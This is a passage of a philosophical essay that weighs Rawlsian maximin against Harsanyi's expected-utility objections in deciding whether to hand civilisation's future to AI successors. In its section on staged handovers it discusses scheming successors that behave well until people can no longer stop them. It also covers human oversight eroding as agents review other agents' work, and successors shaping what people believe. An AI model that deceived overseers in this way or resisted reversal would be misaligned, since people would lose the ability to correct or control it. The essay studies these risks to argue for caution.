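Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. People who care mainly about the near future would give up little, because distant resources would take so long to reach. This could satisfy both Faggella and people who only want a good human future.

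But the deal guarantees the minimum only if the successors keep to it. They would control nearly everything, and humans could not make them honour an old agreement about one solar system. Even successors that honoured it could create great suffering everywhere else. The deal's worst outcome is therefore still about −100, and Hare's principle would not permit the deal unless people could rule that outcome out.

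### Losses that no gain can make up for

The economist Jonathan Aldred (2013), in *Justifying precautionary policies*, offers a way to defend precaution without claiming that gains are unimportant. He appeals to incommensurability, which he uses to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them. A parent can want money badly and still refuse to sell a child at any price. Likewise, someone could agree with Faggella that good successors would be magnificent but deny that this could make up for great and lasting suffering.

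In *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, Aldred (2012) criticises the usual economic argument for precaution. According to that argument, people should avoid irreversible steps because they may later learn something that makes them want their options back. Aldred thinks this misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility, and he interprets irreversibility as incommensurability instead. On this interpretation, a loss could be irreversible because nothing else would make up for it.

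Aldred also argues that the more uncertain people are, the less incommensurability they need to justify precaution, and vice versa. Since people have no usable probability that AI successors would be good, a fairly modest claim about incommensurable losses might be enough to justify refusing a handover. But this principle is qualitative, so it doesn't specify how modest the claim can be.

The same reasoning applies to human control. If no gain can make up for great and lasting suffering, then no benefit of self-government can make up for a human tyranny or the mistreatment of digital minds. Aldred's reading therefore supports keeping human control only if it protects people and other minds against such losses better than handing it over would. The reading also can't rest only on the claim that great suffering and great gains are impossible to compare, because then people would have no reason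 to give priority to avoiding the suffering.

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), the philosopher Rush Stewart argues that incommensurability doesn't rescue precautionary principles from inconsistency. He extends results by Martin Peterson, starting with a two-part principle. Under this principle, people must not choose an option that is more likely than another to lead to catastrophe, but if two options are equally likely to do so, neither is ruled out. Stewart shows that the principle conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, an option is better when its worse outcomes are less likely.

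Suppose two handovers each have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 60 per cent chance of a mediocre result and a 30 per cent chance of an excellent one, while the second has a 30 per cent chance of a mediocre result and a 60 per cent chance of an excellent one. The precautionary principle rules out neither, since catastrophe is equally likely either way. But the second is plainly better, so people should choose only that one. Stewart's proof doesn't assume that people can compare every pair of options, so appealing to incommensurability doesn't avoid its conclusion.

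A defender of precaution can drop the second part and let other considerations decide between equally dangerous options. Stewart acknowledges this and proves another impossibility result for a version without that part. The remaining principle is also very demanding, because any increase in the probability of catastrophe outweighs any gain. People who followed it could not approve AI research that would cure cancer if it raised the probability of c3 by one in a trillion.

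Gardiner's principle is less exposed to this objection because it applies only where people lack usable probabilities. But people can sometimes tell which of two options is more dangerous even when they can't estimate the probability of harm from either. They might know that untested successors are more likely to be cruel than tested ones. Stewart thinks that any plausible precautionary principle would imply something like his first principle wherever such comparisons are possible. Gardiner would have to deny this, or accept that large enough gains can justify a small increase in danger.

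### Which theories of value fit the condition

Whether people should care about gains above the minimum depends largely on what they think makes a future good. The table shows only what succession could add to a good human future, assuming that human control provides one.

| Theory of value | What succession could add | Should people care little about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view: more welfare is always better | Enormous numbers of happy digital minds | No |
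| Critical-level view: only lives above a threshold add value | Enormous numbers of very happy digital minds | No |
| Average view: the average quality of lives matters | Minds with far better lives than humans have | No, if such lives are possible |
| Person-affecting view: only benefits to people who will exist anyway count | Longer and better lives for those people | Yes, if they could get these under human control |
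| Sufficiency view: everyone should have enough | Little or nothing | Yes |
| Suffering-focused view: preventing misery matters most | Less misery, if successors are kinder than people | Yes for added happiness, no for reduced misery |
| Self-government view: people should shape their own future | Nothing that replaces what they lose | Yes |

The total view is the clearest obstacle to maximin here because it sets no level at which a future is good enough. A total utilitarian could still oppose a handover because bad successors are too likely, but that argument depends on probabilities. The sufficiency view fits the condition best, provided human control gives everyone enough. If "everyone" includes wild animals and digital minds, a future that looks satisfactory to most voters could fall far below the minimum.

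A suffering-focused view also changes the ranking of outcomes in the original table. In c2 there is no experience and so no misery, which might make it better than a human future in which some people and animals suffer. Cruel successors would still be the worst case, and maximin would still favour human control as long as people caused less suffering than those successors would.

Many people are unsure which of these theories is right. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates a possible compromise with an imagined parliament of moral theories, which gives half the seats to the total view, 30 per cent to a person-affecting view and 20 per cent to a critical-level view. Members who held the total view would not let the others treat the gains as trivial, and members who held a person-affecting view would refuse to risk everyone alive for minds that might never exist. They could still agree that people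 should stay in control while trying to improve the successors, because waiting for a safer handover can be worthwhile on all three theories.

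## The third condition: intolerable outcomes and no second chance

Rawls's third condition is that the rejected options have intolerable worst outcomes. People who want far more than the minimum may still refuse to gamble for more if they couldn't live with losing. The −100 in the table about AI successors would satisfy this condition, but the figure rests on an assumption that successors might create great and lasting suffering. A handover could also go wrong by leaving nobody to experience anything, or by fixing bad values permanently.

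### Successors with no experience

Some writers would accept unconscious successors as a last resort. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose humanoid robots that learn to imitate humanity's main characteristics, possibly chosen by an algorithm, as insurance against a disaster such as runaway climate change or a lethal pandemic. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that these robots could be "AI zombies", which reason and act but feel nothing.

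*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a published reply, develops this idea before doubting it. Suppose a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of connected beliefs, desires and memories continues, and a machine can have these without feeling anything. People could then survive as zombies, and surviving might even be good for them. Hedonists think only experience makes a life go well, but other philosophers also count satisfied desires, knowledge, virtue and friendship, which a zombie may be able to have.

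The reply's next argument is that few of us would probably want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we wrote or played chess superbly during them. A world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could greatly advance science and culture, but it is doubtful that this would be worth much with no conscious observer.

The sleepwalker example supports the 0 in c2, but it doesn't show that c2 is intolerable. People who turn down the extra years think those years are worthless, and they lose nothing by refusing. Whether c2 is intolerable depends on what it replaces. If humans die out, we lose the lives of anyone the handover kills and every good life that would have followed. If humans live on comfortably beside unconscious machines, the result may be bearable. And if humanity is already doomed, as Lavazza and Vilaça imagine, the alternative is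 an empty world, so a world of zombies would be no worse.

Unconscious successors are a realistic possibility, since the median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey gave some chance that no computer could ever be conscious. Replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would be bad enough to meet the third condition, even if those machines weren't cruel.

### Suffering on a great scale

Discussions of AI catastrophe tend to focus on extinction and the loss of human autonomy. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks this leaves out wellbeing. She is replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who classify the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. She argues that if AI systems compete with people for resources, people might survive with so little that the outcome is as bad as extinction.

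This gives c3 a believable mechanism, because the successors would only have to want the land and energy that people live on, without being cruel. But Vredenburgh's scenario is milder than the one in the table. An outcome as bad as extinction would score about 0, while −100 means suffering so great that an empty universe would be far better. Successors might cause that much suffering if they created vast numbers of digital workers and ignored how they felt. The nearest precedent is how people treat farm animals. It shows that a powerful species can be indifferent to others, but it is weak evidence about machines.

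The weakness of this evidence matters less than it might seem, because Rawls's condition depends on whether the worst outcome is intolerable, not on how much worse than that it is. Even if Vredenburgh's scenario were the worst realistic one, handing the future to AI successors could still lead to an intolerable outcome.

### Bad values made permanent

The table has no column for successors who are conscious, happy and kind to people but pursue mistaken values forever. For example, they might spread wild animals to thousands of planets without ever considering whether the animals suffer.

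*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways AI could make values last. Two of them, permanently loyal machines and a world government without rivals, could entrench a human tyrant. AI might also let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. AI successors could use the same methods.

Permanent mistakes are a realistic possibility partly because people who want good successors have a reason to look for ways to make values last. Good successors, as defined earlier, must have lasting values, so a method that made values last would raise the probability of good successors (p1). It would also make any mistake in those values harder to correct.

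It is less clear that successors with permanently bad values would be intolerable if people were otherwise comfortable. Rawls describes free persons as beings who can revise their final ends and who give first priority to preserving their liberty to do so. Individuals under such successors might keep that liberty in their private lives, but they could never change what their civilisation was for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a possible existential catastrophe, in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

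But people lose the final say in c1 too. If that loss is intolerable in itself, the 100 in c1 must fall below 10, which makes handing over worse than human control in every circumstance, and no one would need maximin to reject it. A maximin argument needs the more limited claim that people could accept losing control to good successors but not to bad ones whom nobody can correct.

### Choosing for good, and for others

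People can often tolerate a mistake if they can undo it. For this reason Rawls distinguishes choosing from agreeing. A person can rationally choose to take a chance, intending to repair the damage if things go badly. The parties in the original position instead make a permanent agreement, with "no second chance". They must be able to honour it in good faith even if the worst happens to the people they represent.

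The parties therefore consider what Rawls calls the strains of commitment, meaning how hard it would be for those who fared worst under the principles to live by them willingly. Someone whose representative had agreed to average utility, and who then lost their religious freedom, couldn't object that the loss was unforeseen, because the parties had known it might happen. So the parties can't sincerely agree to average utility while a safer principle is available. *The Strains of Commitment* notes that, on some readings, this is the key to Rawls's argument against utilitarianism.

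Rawls's agreement lasts because people keep to it, so it is in danger if those at the bottom can't bear it, whereas a handover would last because the successors would be too powerful to remove. It would survive even if everyone resented it, and the successors might prevent resentment by controlling what people believe. The strains of commitment are therefore a poor guide to whether a handover would last.

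They are a better guide to what people may agree to on behalf of others. The living generation would be committing descendants who had not agreed to anything. Like Rawls's trustees, it couldn't in good faith accept terms that those descendants might spend their whole lives wanting to escape.

Every generation binds later ones to some extent. People write constitutions, build cities on coasts and drive species to extinction, and their great-grandchildren have no say in it. A handover is different because it puts descendants' basic standing at risk and removes their means of changing the arrangement. Later generations can still hand over control if this one keeps it, but they can't take it back if this one gives it up. Waiting has drawbacks, though, and the asymmetry would disappear if human control ended in catastrophe first.

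The strains argument can't explain what is wrong with extinction, because an extinct humanity has no descendants to bear the strain. The complaint would have to come from people alive at the time, who might lose their lives or the future they had hoped for. Rawls adds that the problem would have to be set aside if every option carried similar risks. People in control might set up a lasting tyranny, which their descendants could also find unbearable. In that case, the argument favours human control only if its worst outcomes are milder or easier to escape.

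The successionists in Vox's report don't find replacement hard to accept, but trustees can't go by their own tastes. Rawls says that parties who gambled with a minority's liberty of conscience, hoping to be in the majority, would show that they didn't take people's convictions seriously. Someone who would welcome being replaced can accept it for themselves, but not on behalf of everyone else. Successionists could reply that refusing a handover imposes other people's convictions on them. It does, but they could still try to change people's minds, an option their opponents would lose after a handover.

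### Whether successors are owed a justification

Rawls's parties represent persons with two moral powers: a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise an idea of a good life. Conscious successors might have both powers. If they do, the choice may have to be acceptable to them too.

*Against Coercion* (2026), which treats AI alignment as a social contract, argues that values need not be tied to biology. AIs that came to value their own autonomy could respect ours, and we could respect theirs in return. The paper's criteria are that an agent starts actions on its own, responds to reasons and has a stable personality. It points out that human brains also change throughout life, and that people keep their rights as long as the changes come from within. These criteria don't obviously require experience, so even the unconscious machines of c2 might meet them.

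Including successors changes the argument less than successionists might hope. A successor that is never built has no life that could go badly, so it is hard to see who could complain. The successors who do exist may be the main victims in c3, so a trustee who might be representing a digital mind would fear a handover that could lead to c3. But that trustee would also fear human control without rights for digital minds, so including successors makes both options look more dangerous. The respect described in *Against Coercion* is also mutual, and people couldn't count on it from successors whose values they couldn't check.

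### The climate precedent

The closest precedent for using the strains of commitment in this way concerns climate change. In *Runaway climate change*, McKinnon (2009) gives two Rawlsian arguments for strong precautions against the catastrophes that could follow if warming passed a tipping point. She finds both persuasive but thinks the argument from "unbearable strains" is stronger. In Rawls's terms, people living after the tipping point would have to accept an arrangement that let earlier generations keep emitting for their own benefit. If the catastrophe is bad enough, nobody could reasonably expect them to accept that arrangement, so the earlier generations must not take the risk.

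McKinnon thinks strong uncertainty about these catastrophes makes the case for action more persuasive, given how bad they would be. Other defenders of precaution convert the uncertainty into a form that risk assessment can handle. She welcomes their support as part of what Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people favour the same policy for different reasons.

McKinnon's argument, like Shue's, carries over fairly well to a handover that might lead to c3 or to permanent bad values. But the evidence is weaker, because climate scientists can study ice sheets and ocean currents, while the case for c3 rests mostly on a plausible mechanism. There is also less agreement between the two approaches. The optimist who assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would calculate that people should hand over the future, while someone following McKinnon's reasoning would refuse.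 The two might still agree to try a reversible handover before an irreversible one.

### A staged handover

Suppose a staged handover with reversible steps is worth 60 in c1, because good successors achieve less while people hold them back. In c2 and c3, it is worth 5, because people notice the problem and take back control after some harm and expense.

| | c1: conscious and good | c2: no experience | c3: great and lasting suffering | Worst outcome |
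|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate handover | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Staged handover | 60 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Continued human control | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin still selects continued human control, because 10 is better than 5. But a 5 is a setback that people can live with, so the third condition fails. Rawls requires every rejected option to have outcomes far below the guaranteeable level. The staged handover has none, so his reasoning doesn't support using maximin against it. People can still use maximin to reject the immediate handover by comparing it with human control alone, just as Rawls's parties compare principles two at a time.

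Rawls gives an example of how maximin goes wrong when the worst outcomes are close together. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always favours the second option. If n is a million, a person who follows the rule gives up the chance of a million to be sure of at least a millionth. Rawls answers that such cases can't arise for his principles of justice, because the principles limit which inequalities are possible, but choices about AI have no such limits.

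Expected utility and minimax regret can both favour the staged handover:

- **Expected utility:** the staged handover is worth 60 × p1 + 5 × (1 − p1) = 5 + 55 × p1. This is more than 10 when p1 is above 1/11, or about 0.09.
- **Minimax regret:** the largest possible regret is 40 for the staged handover, 90 for human control and 110 for the immediate handover.

The person who could say only that p1 was between 0.3 and 0.6 can now use expected utility to choose between a staged handover and human control, because the staged handover is worth between 21.5 and 38, which is more than human control is worth. Even if p1 were as low as 0.03, the staged handover would be worth more than 6, which is less than 4 below the value of human control.

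A follower of Rawls might still object to some of the steps. Rawls gives basic liberties priority and permits limits on them only to prepare for a time when the limits are no longer justified. Letting an AI run a power grid doesn't obviously affect anyone's basic liberties, but putting one in charge of elections might, even if people could reverse the decision.

### Whether people could reverse it

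The staged handover is worth 5 in c3 only if people can take back control from cruel successors. Scheming successors would behave well until people could no longer stop them, so an attempt to take back control is most likely to fail when it is most needed. If the attempt could realistically fail, the worst outcome of the staged handover is −100, the same as for an immediate handover, and the third condition holds again.

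Expected utility is more forgiving. Let r be the probability that reversal fails in c3, and assume that it always works in c2. For the pessimist who put the three probabilities at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the staged handover is worth:

0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × (5 × (1 − r) − 100 × r) = 21.5 − 31.5 × r

This is better than 10 as long as r is below about 0.37. The pessimist would therefore accept even a one-in-three chance of failure, while someone using maximin couldn't accept any realistic chance.

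Reversal also depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how this ability can weaken inside AI companies. Staff review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have checked it. The agents produce so much that reviewers have to approve it without proper scrutiny or hand the reviewing to more agents. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) warns that people may keep their roles after they have lost effective control.

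*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can't rebuild lost human abilities in the normal way. Rebuilding would take large, lasting investments that would have to compete with AI systems already doing the work well. For example, if medical schools stopped teaching doctors to diagnose patients without AI, restoring that skill could take decades, and patients might get worse care in the meantime. The paper leaves open where the threshold lies for any major system. It also warns that formal ways to object can make matters worse, because people may accept even bolder delegations if they see that officials have registered and apparently reviewed their complaints.

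*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a high standard for claims that people have permanently lost control. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation isn't enough, and anyone who makes the claim has to show that people have no realistic way to restore control. That standard is reasonable when the question is whether people have already lost control. But before a step in a handover, those who want to take it should have to show that people could reverse it.

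Dividing a handover into steps can also hide how dangerous it is overall. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, points out that one more use of AI rarely adds enough risk to trigger a precautionary principle, even when all the uses together would. Suppose a handover has 100 steps, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Each step looks safe, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Vredenburgh says precautionary principles don't specify whether to assess one choice or the whole set, and she doubts politicians will take the longer view. But people planning a handover would be choosing the whole sequence, so they should assess all of it before the first step.

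In a staged handover, a long run of successful steps would be only weak evidence that the next one was safe. Vredenburgh compares gradual risks from AI to a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves over decades, and the system still withstood shocks until the reserves fell below a tipping point. Central banks now use stress tests to look for such weaknesses. People could run a similar test by switching the successors off for a week and running the courts and power grids themselves. This would show whether people still had the skills, but not whether the successors would give up power when they had more to lose.

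Planners might also count on small early failures to reveal bad successors. Vredenburgh objects morally to a similar strategy, in which a regulator permits weak safety measures, hoping an accident will build support for a ban on AI. The regulator would be using the accident's victims as a mere means. Planners could avoid this objection by trying to prevent every failure and learning from those that happened anyway.

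A staged handover becomes succession only when people give up their last means of reversing it. Until then, they have the final say, and the arrangement is human control with a lot of delegation. At that last step, they would face the original choice between human control and an irreversible handover. They would know much more about the successors by then, but mainly about how the successors behave while people can still switch them off.

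## Harsanyi's objection: worst cases that are improbable

A long and successful staged handover might convince people that cruel successors were very unlikely, but hardly that they were impossible, so people would still face some chance of c3 at the last, irreversible step. As long as c3 counts as realistic, maximin requires the same choice whether that chance is one in three or one in a million. Harsanyi thought no rational person could follow such a rule. This objection is separate from his claim that people can't avoid using probabilities, and it applies even when everyone agrees on the probability.

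### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi imagines a person in New York choosing between two job offers. One job, in New York, is tedious and badly paid. The other, in Chicago, is interesting and well paid, but it starts the next day, so the person would have to fly there and might die in a crash.

| | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Alive, with a poor job | Alive, with a poor job |
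| Chicago job | Dead | Alive, with an excellent job |

This choice has the same structure as the one about AI successors with c2 left out. One option is modest and safe, and the other turns out either excellent or terrible. Maximin selects the New York job because a poor job is better than death, however safe the plane is and however much the person wants to live in Chicago. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

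His argument from this example has five steps:

1. A rational person doesn't let a decision depend entirely on a bad outcome that they consider extremely unlikely.
2. Maximin makes people do this, as the Chicago case shows, so it isn't a rational rule in general.
3. It does give reasonable advice in some situations, but only where its choice has an expected utility as high, or almost as high, as any other option's.
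4. Where the two rules lead to very different results, the reasonable choice is always the one with the higher expected utility.
5. So nobody has a good reason to follow maximin instead of maximizing expected utility.

Harsanyi was writing about justice, not about handing the future to AI successors, although he expected "robots and computers truly competitive with humans" to raise difficult moral dilemmas.

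### Continuity

The first step is what Harsanyi calls a continuity requirement. Decision theorists usually state it with three outcomes, where A is better than B and B is better than C. If the chance of C is small enough, a rational person will prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain.

To see how maximin violates this, set c2 aside, so that successors are either good (c1) or cruel (c3). The expected utility of handing over is then:

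100 × (1 − p3) − 100 × p3 = 100 − 200 × p3

As p3 falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent, the expected value rises smoothly from 80 to 98 to 99.8. The worst outcome stays at −100 until p3 reaches zero, when it jumps to 100. Someone who follows maximin would therefore value the option the same whether c3 had a one in a trillion chance or was nearly certain, and would value it differently only if c3 had no chance at all.

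Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would let people cross most streets, because being killed by a car is usually too unlikely to count. But maximin would still switch abruptly from ignoring a bad outcome to giving it full weight. The switch would just happen at whatever probability threshold people chose instead of at zero.

A person can refuse to trade something away and still accept a small enough risk to it. Aldred's parent, who would not sell a child at any price, seems to treat losing the child as too terrible for continuity to apply. But the same parent will drive the child to a birthday party, accepting a tiny chance of a fatal crash for an afternoon's fun. Someone might similarly object that c3 is too terrible for continuity to apply, but even if they think no gain could make up for great and lasting suffering, they still have to say how large a chance of it is too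 large.

### How small a chance is small enough

With the values in the table, handing over has the higher expected utility whenever p3 is below 45 per cent. If p3 is 1 per cent, handing over has an expected utility of 98 and keeping control has 10, yet maximin still favours keeping control. Putting c2 back lowers the threshold only a little, to 40 per cent if there is a 10 per cent chance that the successors would have no experience.

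The break-even probability depends much more on how bad c3 is. If c3 is worth −10,000, a 1 per cent chance of it lowers the score for handing over to −1, and the break-even probability is about 0.9 per cent.

There is a simple formula behind these figures. Let G be the gain, the distance from human control up to c1, and let D be the drop, the distance from human control down to c3. Handing over has the higher expected utility when:

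p3 < G / (G + D)

| Value of c1 | Value of c3 | Gain (G) | Drop (D) | Break-even chance of c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 100 | −10,000 | 90 | 10,010 | About 0.9% |
| 11 | −100 | 1 | 110 | About 0.9% |
| 11 | −10,000 | 1 | 10,010 | About 0.01% |

Two of Rawls's conditions appear in this formula. G is small if people care little about gains above the minimum, and D is large if the worst outcome is intolerable. A small G or a large D lowers the threshold, and the two together lower it a great deal. If there were good grounds for putting p3 at 1 per cent or more, keeping control would have the higher expected utility in every row but the first.

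People who accept Harsanyi's objection can therefore still refuse a handover because of an improbable worst case, but they have to defend the numbers they use. For example, they would have to explain why cruel successors would be worth −10,000 and not −100, which is hard when the main evidence for c3 is a plausible mechanism.

### Rawls's replies

Rawls agrees with Harsanyi about maximin as a general rule, and defends it only for the very unusual conditions of the original position.

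Rawls could add that the Chicago case meets only his condition about intolerable outcomes. Airlines have long safety records, so usable probabilities exist. The New York job is tedious and badly paid, so the minimum isn't satisfactory and the person cares a lot about doing better. If the New York job were nearly as good as the one in Chicago, and the plane were a new design that nobody had flown, staying in New York would look sensible.

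The choice about AI successors resembles the changed story because nobody has a safety record for successors. But it also resembles the original story, because the table assigns 100 to good successors and 10 to human control. Rawls treats the satisfactory minimum as crucial and the missing probabilities as minor, so he would have little reason to recommend maximin here. Harsanyi's objection counts against people who accept the value of 100 and still appeal to the worst case.

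Another possible reply is that the traveller risks only their own life. Peres (2021) notes in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* that social norms often require people to be especially prudent when they decide for others. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Johan Gustafsson argues that Rawls's parties would reject the difference principle. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* responds that Gustafsson's models assume the point in dispute, that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group.

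Deciding for others is a good reason to be more cautious about a handover than about one's own flight to Chicago. It doesn't justify unlimited caution, because a pilot with 200 passengers also decides for others and still accepts a small risk of a crash.

Rawls gave a different defence in 1974, which Harsanyi attacks in a postscript. It responded to Harsanyi's use of small-scale examples against the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle would give the drug to the patient with cancer because they are worse off. Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which isn't meant for situations this small.

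Harsanyi found the answer inept, because a health service that treats hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice as the doctor, and nobody could say at what number of people moral principles should change. He seems right. Although succession would be the largest decision anyone ever made, a defender of caution about AI shouldn't rely on its size. The decision's permanence is more relevant, because it affects how bad a mistake would be.

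### Rawls's own hard case

Rawls's own example of maximin going wrong, with its payoffs of 0, n, 1/n and 1, is at least as awkward as the Chicago case:

| | First circumstance | Second circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 0 | n |
| Second option | 1/n | 1 |

Rawls accepts that choosing the second option, as maximin requires, might be reasonable when n is small. Judged by expected value, that choice quickly becomes unreasonable as n grows. When n is 10, the first option has the higher expected value unless the first circumstance is more than about 98.9 per cent likely. When n is 1,000, that threshold rises to about 99.9999 per cent.

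Rawls answers that such choices don't arise for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Critics had imagined a case where a billion dollars for the rich depends on a penny for the poor. Rawls says that in a society that follows his principles, the higher incomes of the better off tend to pay for training or organisation that also helps everyone else, and open competition gradually reduces large inequalities. Economic and political facts limit the options, and he thinks a theory of justice may rely on those facts.

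The same answer doesn't work for AI successors, because no known mechanism keeps the gains from a handover in proportion to the difference between worst cases. Suppose the worst realistic outcome is a permanent tyranny worth −99 under human control and an outcome worth −100 under successors. In all other circumstances, human control is worth 10 and handing over is worth 100. Maximin then favours human control because its worst case is one point better, even though people give up 90 points in every other case.

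Rawls's three conditions handle this case better than his claim about the basic structure does. With a minimum of −99, two of the conditions fail, so he would not recommend maximin. But the rule then avoids an absurd result only because it does not apply, which means defenders of human control cannot use it.

### Do the conditions do any work of their own?

Harsanyi claims that maximin is reasonable only where it roughly agrees with expected utility. This is a greater threat to Rawls, because it might make Rawls's conditions redundant. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Harsanyi quotes, similarly expected maximin and utilitarianism to have much the same consequences in the real world, and thought maximin would be unacceptable if they didn't.

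To test the claim, take a case that suits Rawls. Suppose people care so little about gains above the minimum that c1 is worth only 11. With a 1 per cent chance of c3, handing over scores:

0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 100 = 9.89

This is just below the 10 for human control, so both rules favour keeping control. If the chance of c3 drops to 0.1 per cent, handing over scores about 10.89, and only maximin still favours keeping control. A person who follows maximin then gives up about 0.89 points, and could never give up more than one, because handing over can't be worth more than 11.

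In any choice, the most expected utility people can lose by following maximin is the difference between the best outcome they turn down and the minimum they secure. Rawls's condition about gains requires them to care little about that difference. So whenever the condition holds, maximin's choice is almost as good as any other by Harsanyi's own measure, and Harsanyi is right on this point.

The conditions are still useful, because they let people see, without estimating p3, that they would give up at most one point by following maximin. Hubin's reconstruction then requires only that c3 not be negligible. Harsanyi could call this a shortcut to the choice with the highest expected utility, and Rawls might not object.

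The conditions also bear on where the utilities come from. Harsanyi infers them from people's choices. If someone pays $5 for a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, he concludes that the $1,000 matters to them at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. Likewise, if someone refuses a handover when the chance of c3 is 1 per cent, he would have to conclude that the drop matters to them at least 99 times as much as the gain. If they had written 100 and −100 in the table, he could say those numbers were wrong.

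But if people may correct the numbers after each choice, almost any refusal turns out to maximize expected utility, and the claim that maximin is reasonable only when it agrees with expected utility has very little content. Rawls made a similar point about a "suitably doctored utility function". His own function represents what free and equal citizens need, whatever they prefer. Someone who puts c3 at −10,000 likewise needs a reason that doesn't just restate their refusal, such as how many victims there would be and what they would suffer. Rawls's conditions require reasons of this kind.

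No finite numbers can represent the preferences of a person who sees some gain in a handover but refuses it whenever c3 has any probability above zero, so adjusting the numbers does not answer the continuity objection. A defender of maximin could try valuing c3 at minus infinity, but this would be a poor defence of human control. If there were any chance that people who kept control would later lose it to cruel AIs, human control would also be worth minus infinity, and expected utility could no longer rank the options.

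Harsanyi's argument leaves out a practical advantage of simple principles. Rawls thinks that even parties who wanted to maximize average utility would have strong reasons to adopt his principles, because self-interest and group interest are so common in politics and total utility is so hard to measure. A handover has the same problem, since the companies that build the successors would probably supply many of the estimates of p3. If c3 is worth −10,000, a company could reverse the verdict by getting people to accept a p3 of 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and few outsiders could tell which estimate was better.

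Under maximin, companies have less to gain by biasing an estimate, although they could still argue that c3 was unrealistic. Harsanyi himself accepts maximin as an approximate rule in studies of income tax, where economists can use it without comparing different people's utilities in detail.

### Aversion to risk, or to unknown probabilities

People are often drawn to worst-case reasoning because they don't know the odds. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses outcomes to which nobody can assign probabilities and mentions AI as a possible example. It finds serious problems with using maximin in such cases, though it calls the rule tempting.

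In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity-aversion from risk-avoidance. An ambiguity-averse person who can't assign sharp probabilities decides as if the probabilities were unfavourable. A risk-avoidant person gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are sharp. Either attitude can support giving worst cases extra attention without ignoring other outcomes. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for both Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that their supporters should care about.

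The table about AI successors illustrates the difference. Suppose people know only that p3 lies between 0 and 60 per cent. An ambiguity-averse person who assumes the worst figure values handing over at −20, and refuses. Then researchers establish that p3 is exactly 30 per cent. The same person now values handing over at 40, and accepts, although the chance of great and lasting suffering is almost one in three. Someone who had opposed the handover out of concern for the possible victims would not be reassured by the finding.

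Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains how Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility handles such a case. The chooser starts with the worst outcome, since they are sure of getting at least that. They then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. This is just another way to calculate ordinary expected utility. Buchak's change is to put each of those probabilities through a function, r, which represents the chooser's attitude to risk:

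Handing over = −100 + r(1 − p3) × 200

- If r leaves probabilities as they are, this equals the ordinary expected utility, 100 − 200 × p3.
- If r squares them, which is one of Buchak's examples, a 70 per cent chance of good successors counts as 49 per cent. Handing over is then worth −2 when p3 is 30 per cent, so the chooser refuses. The break-even probability falls from 45 to about 26 per cent.
- If r turns every probability below 1 into 0, only the worst outcome counts, and the chooser follows maximin.

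Harsanyi does not need r because he thinks utilities already express how much each outcome matters. Peres explains that Buchak treats a person's attitude to risk as a third element, which neither probabilities nor utilities can capture. Buchak's theory therefore lets people be cautious without exaggerating how bad c3 would be.

However, it doesn't justify unlimited caution. Someone who accepts the table's values would refuse a handover when p3 is 1 per cent only if their r raised probabilities to about the 60th power. Such a person would not bet one dollar on a fair coin for a prize of a billion billion dollars, even if every dollar were worth the same to them.

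In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak proposes that people give more weight to a policy's worse possible consequences while still giving some weight to the better ones. She offers this as an alternative to the precautionary principle, one that often leads to similar recommendations but takes account of the downsides of precautions. Her approach also satisfies Harsanyi's continuity requirement in the case of a handover, since a chooser who squares probabilities will accept a small enough chance of c3.

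Her rule for imposing risks on other people, which Weithman quotes, is to assume that they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless we know otherwise. Most of the people a handover would affect haven't been born, so nobody knows their attitudes and the cautious assumption applies. But the same assumption applies to the risks of keeping human control. If keeping control were as likely as handing over to lead to an outcome worth −100, anyone with a risk attitude short of maximin would prefer handing over in this simplified table, because the other possible outcome of handing over is better.

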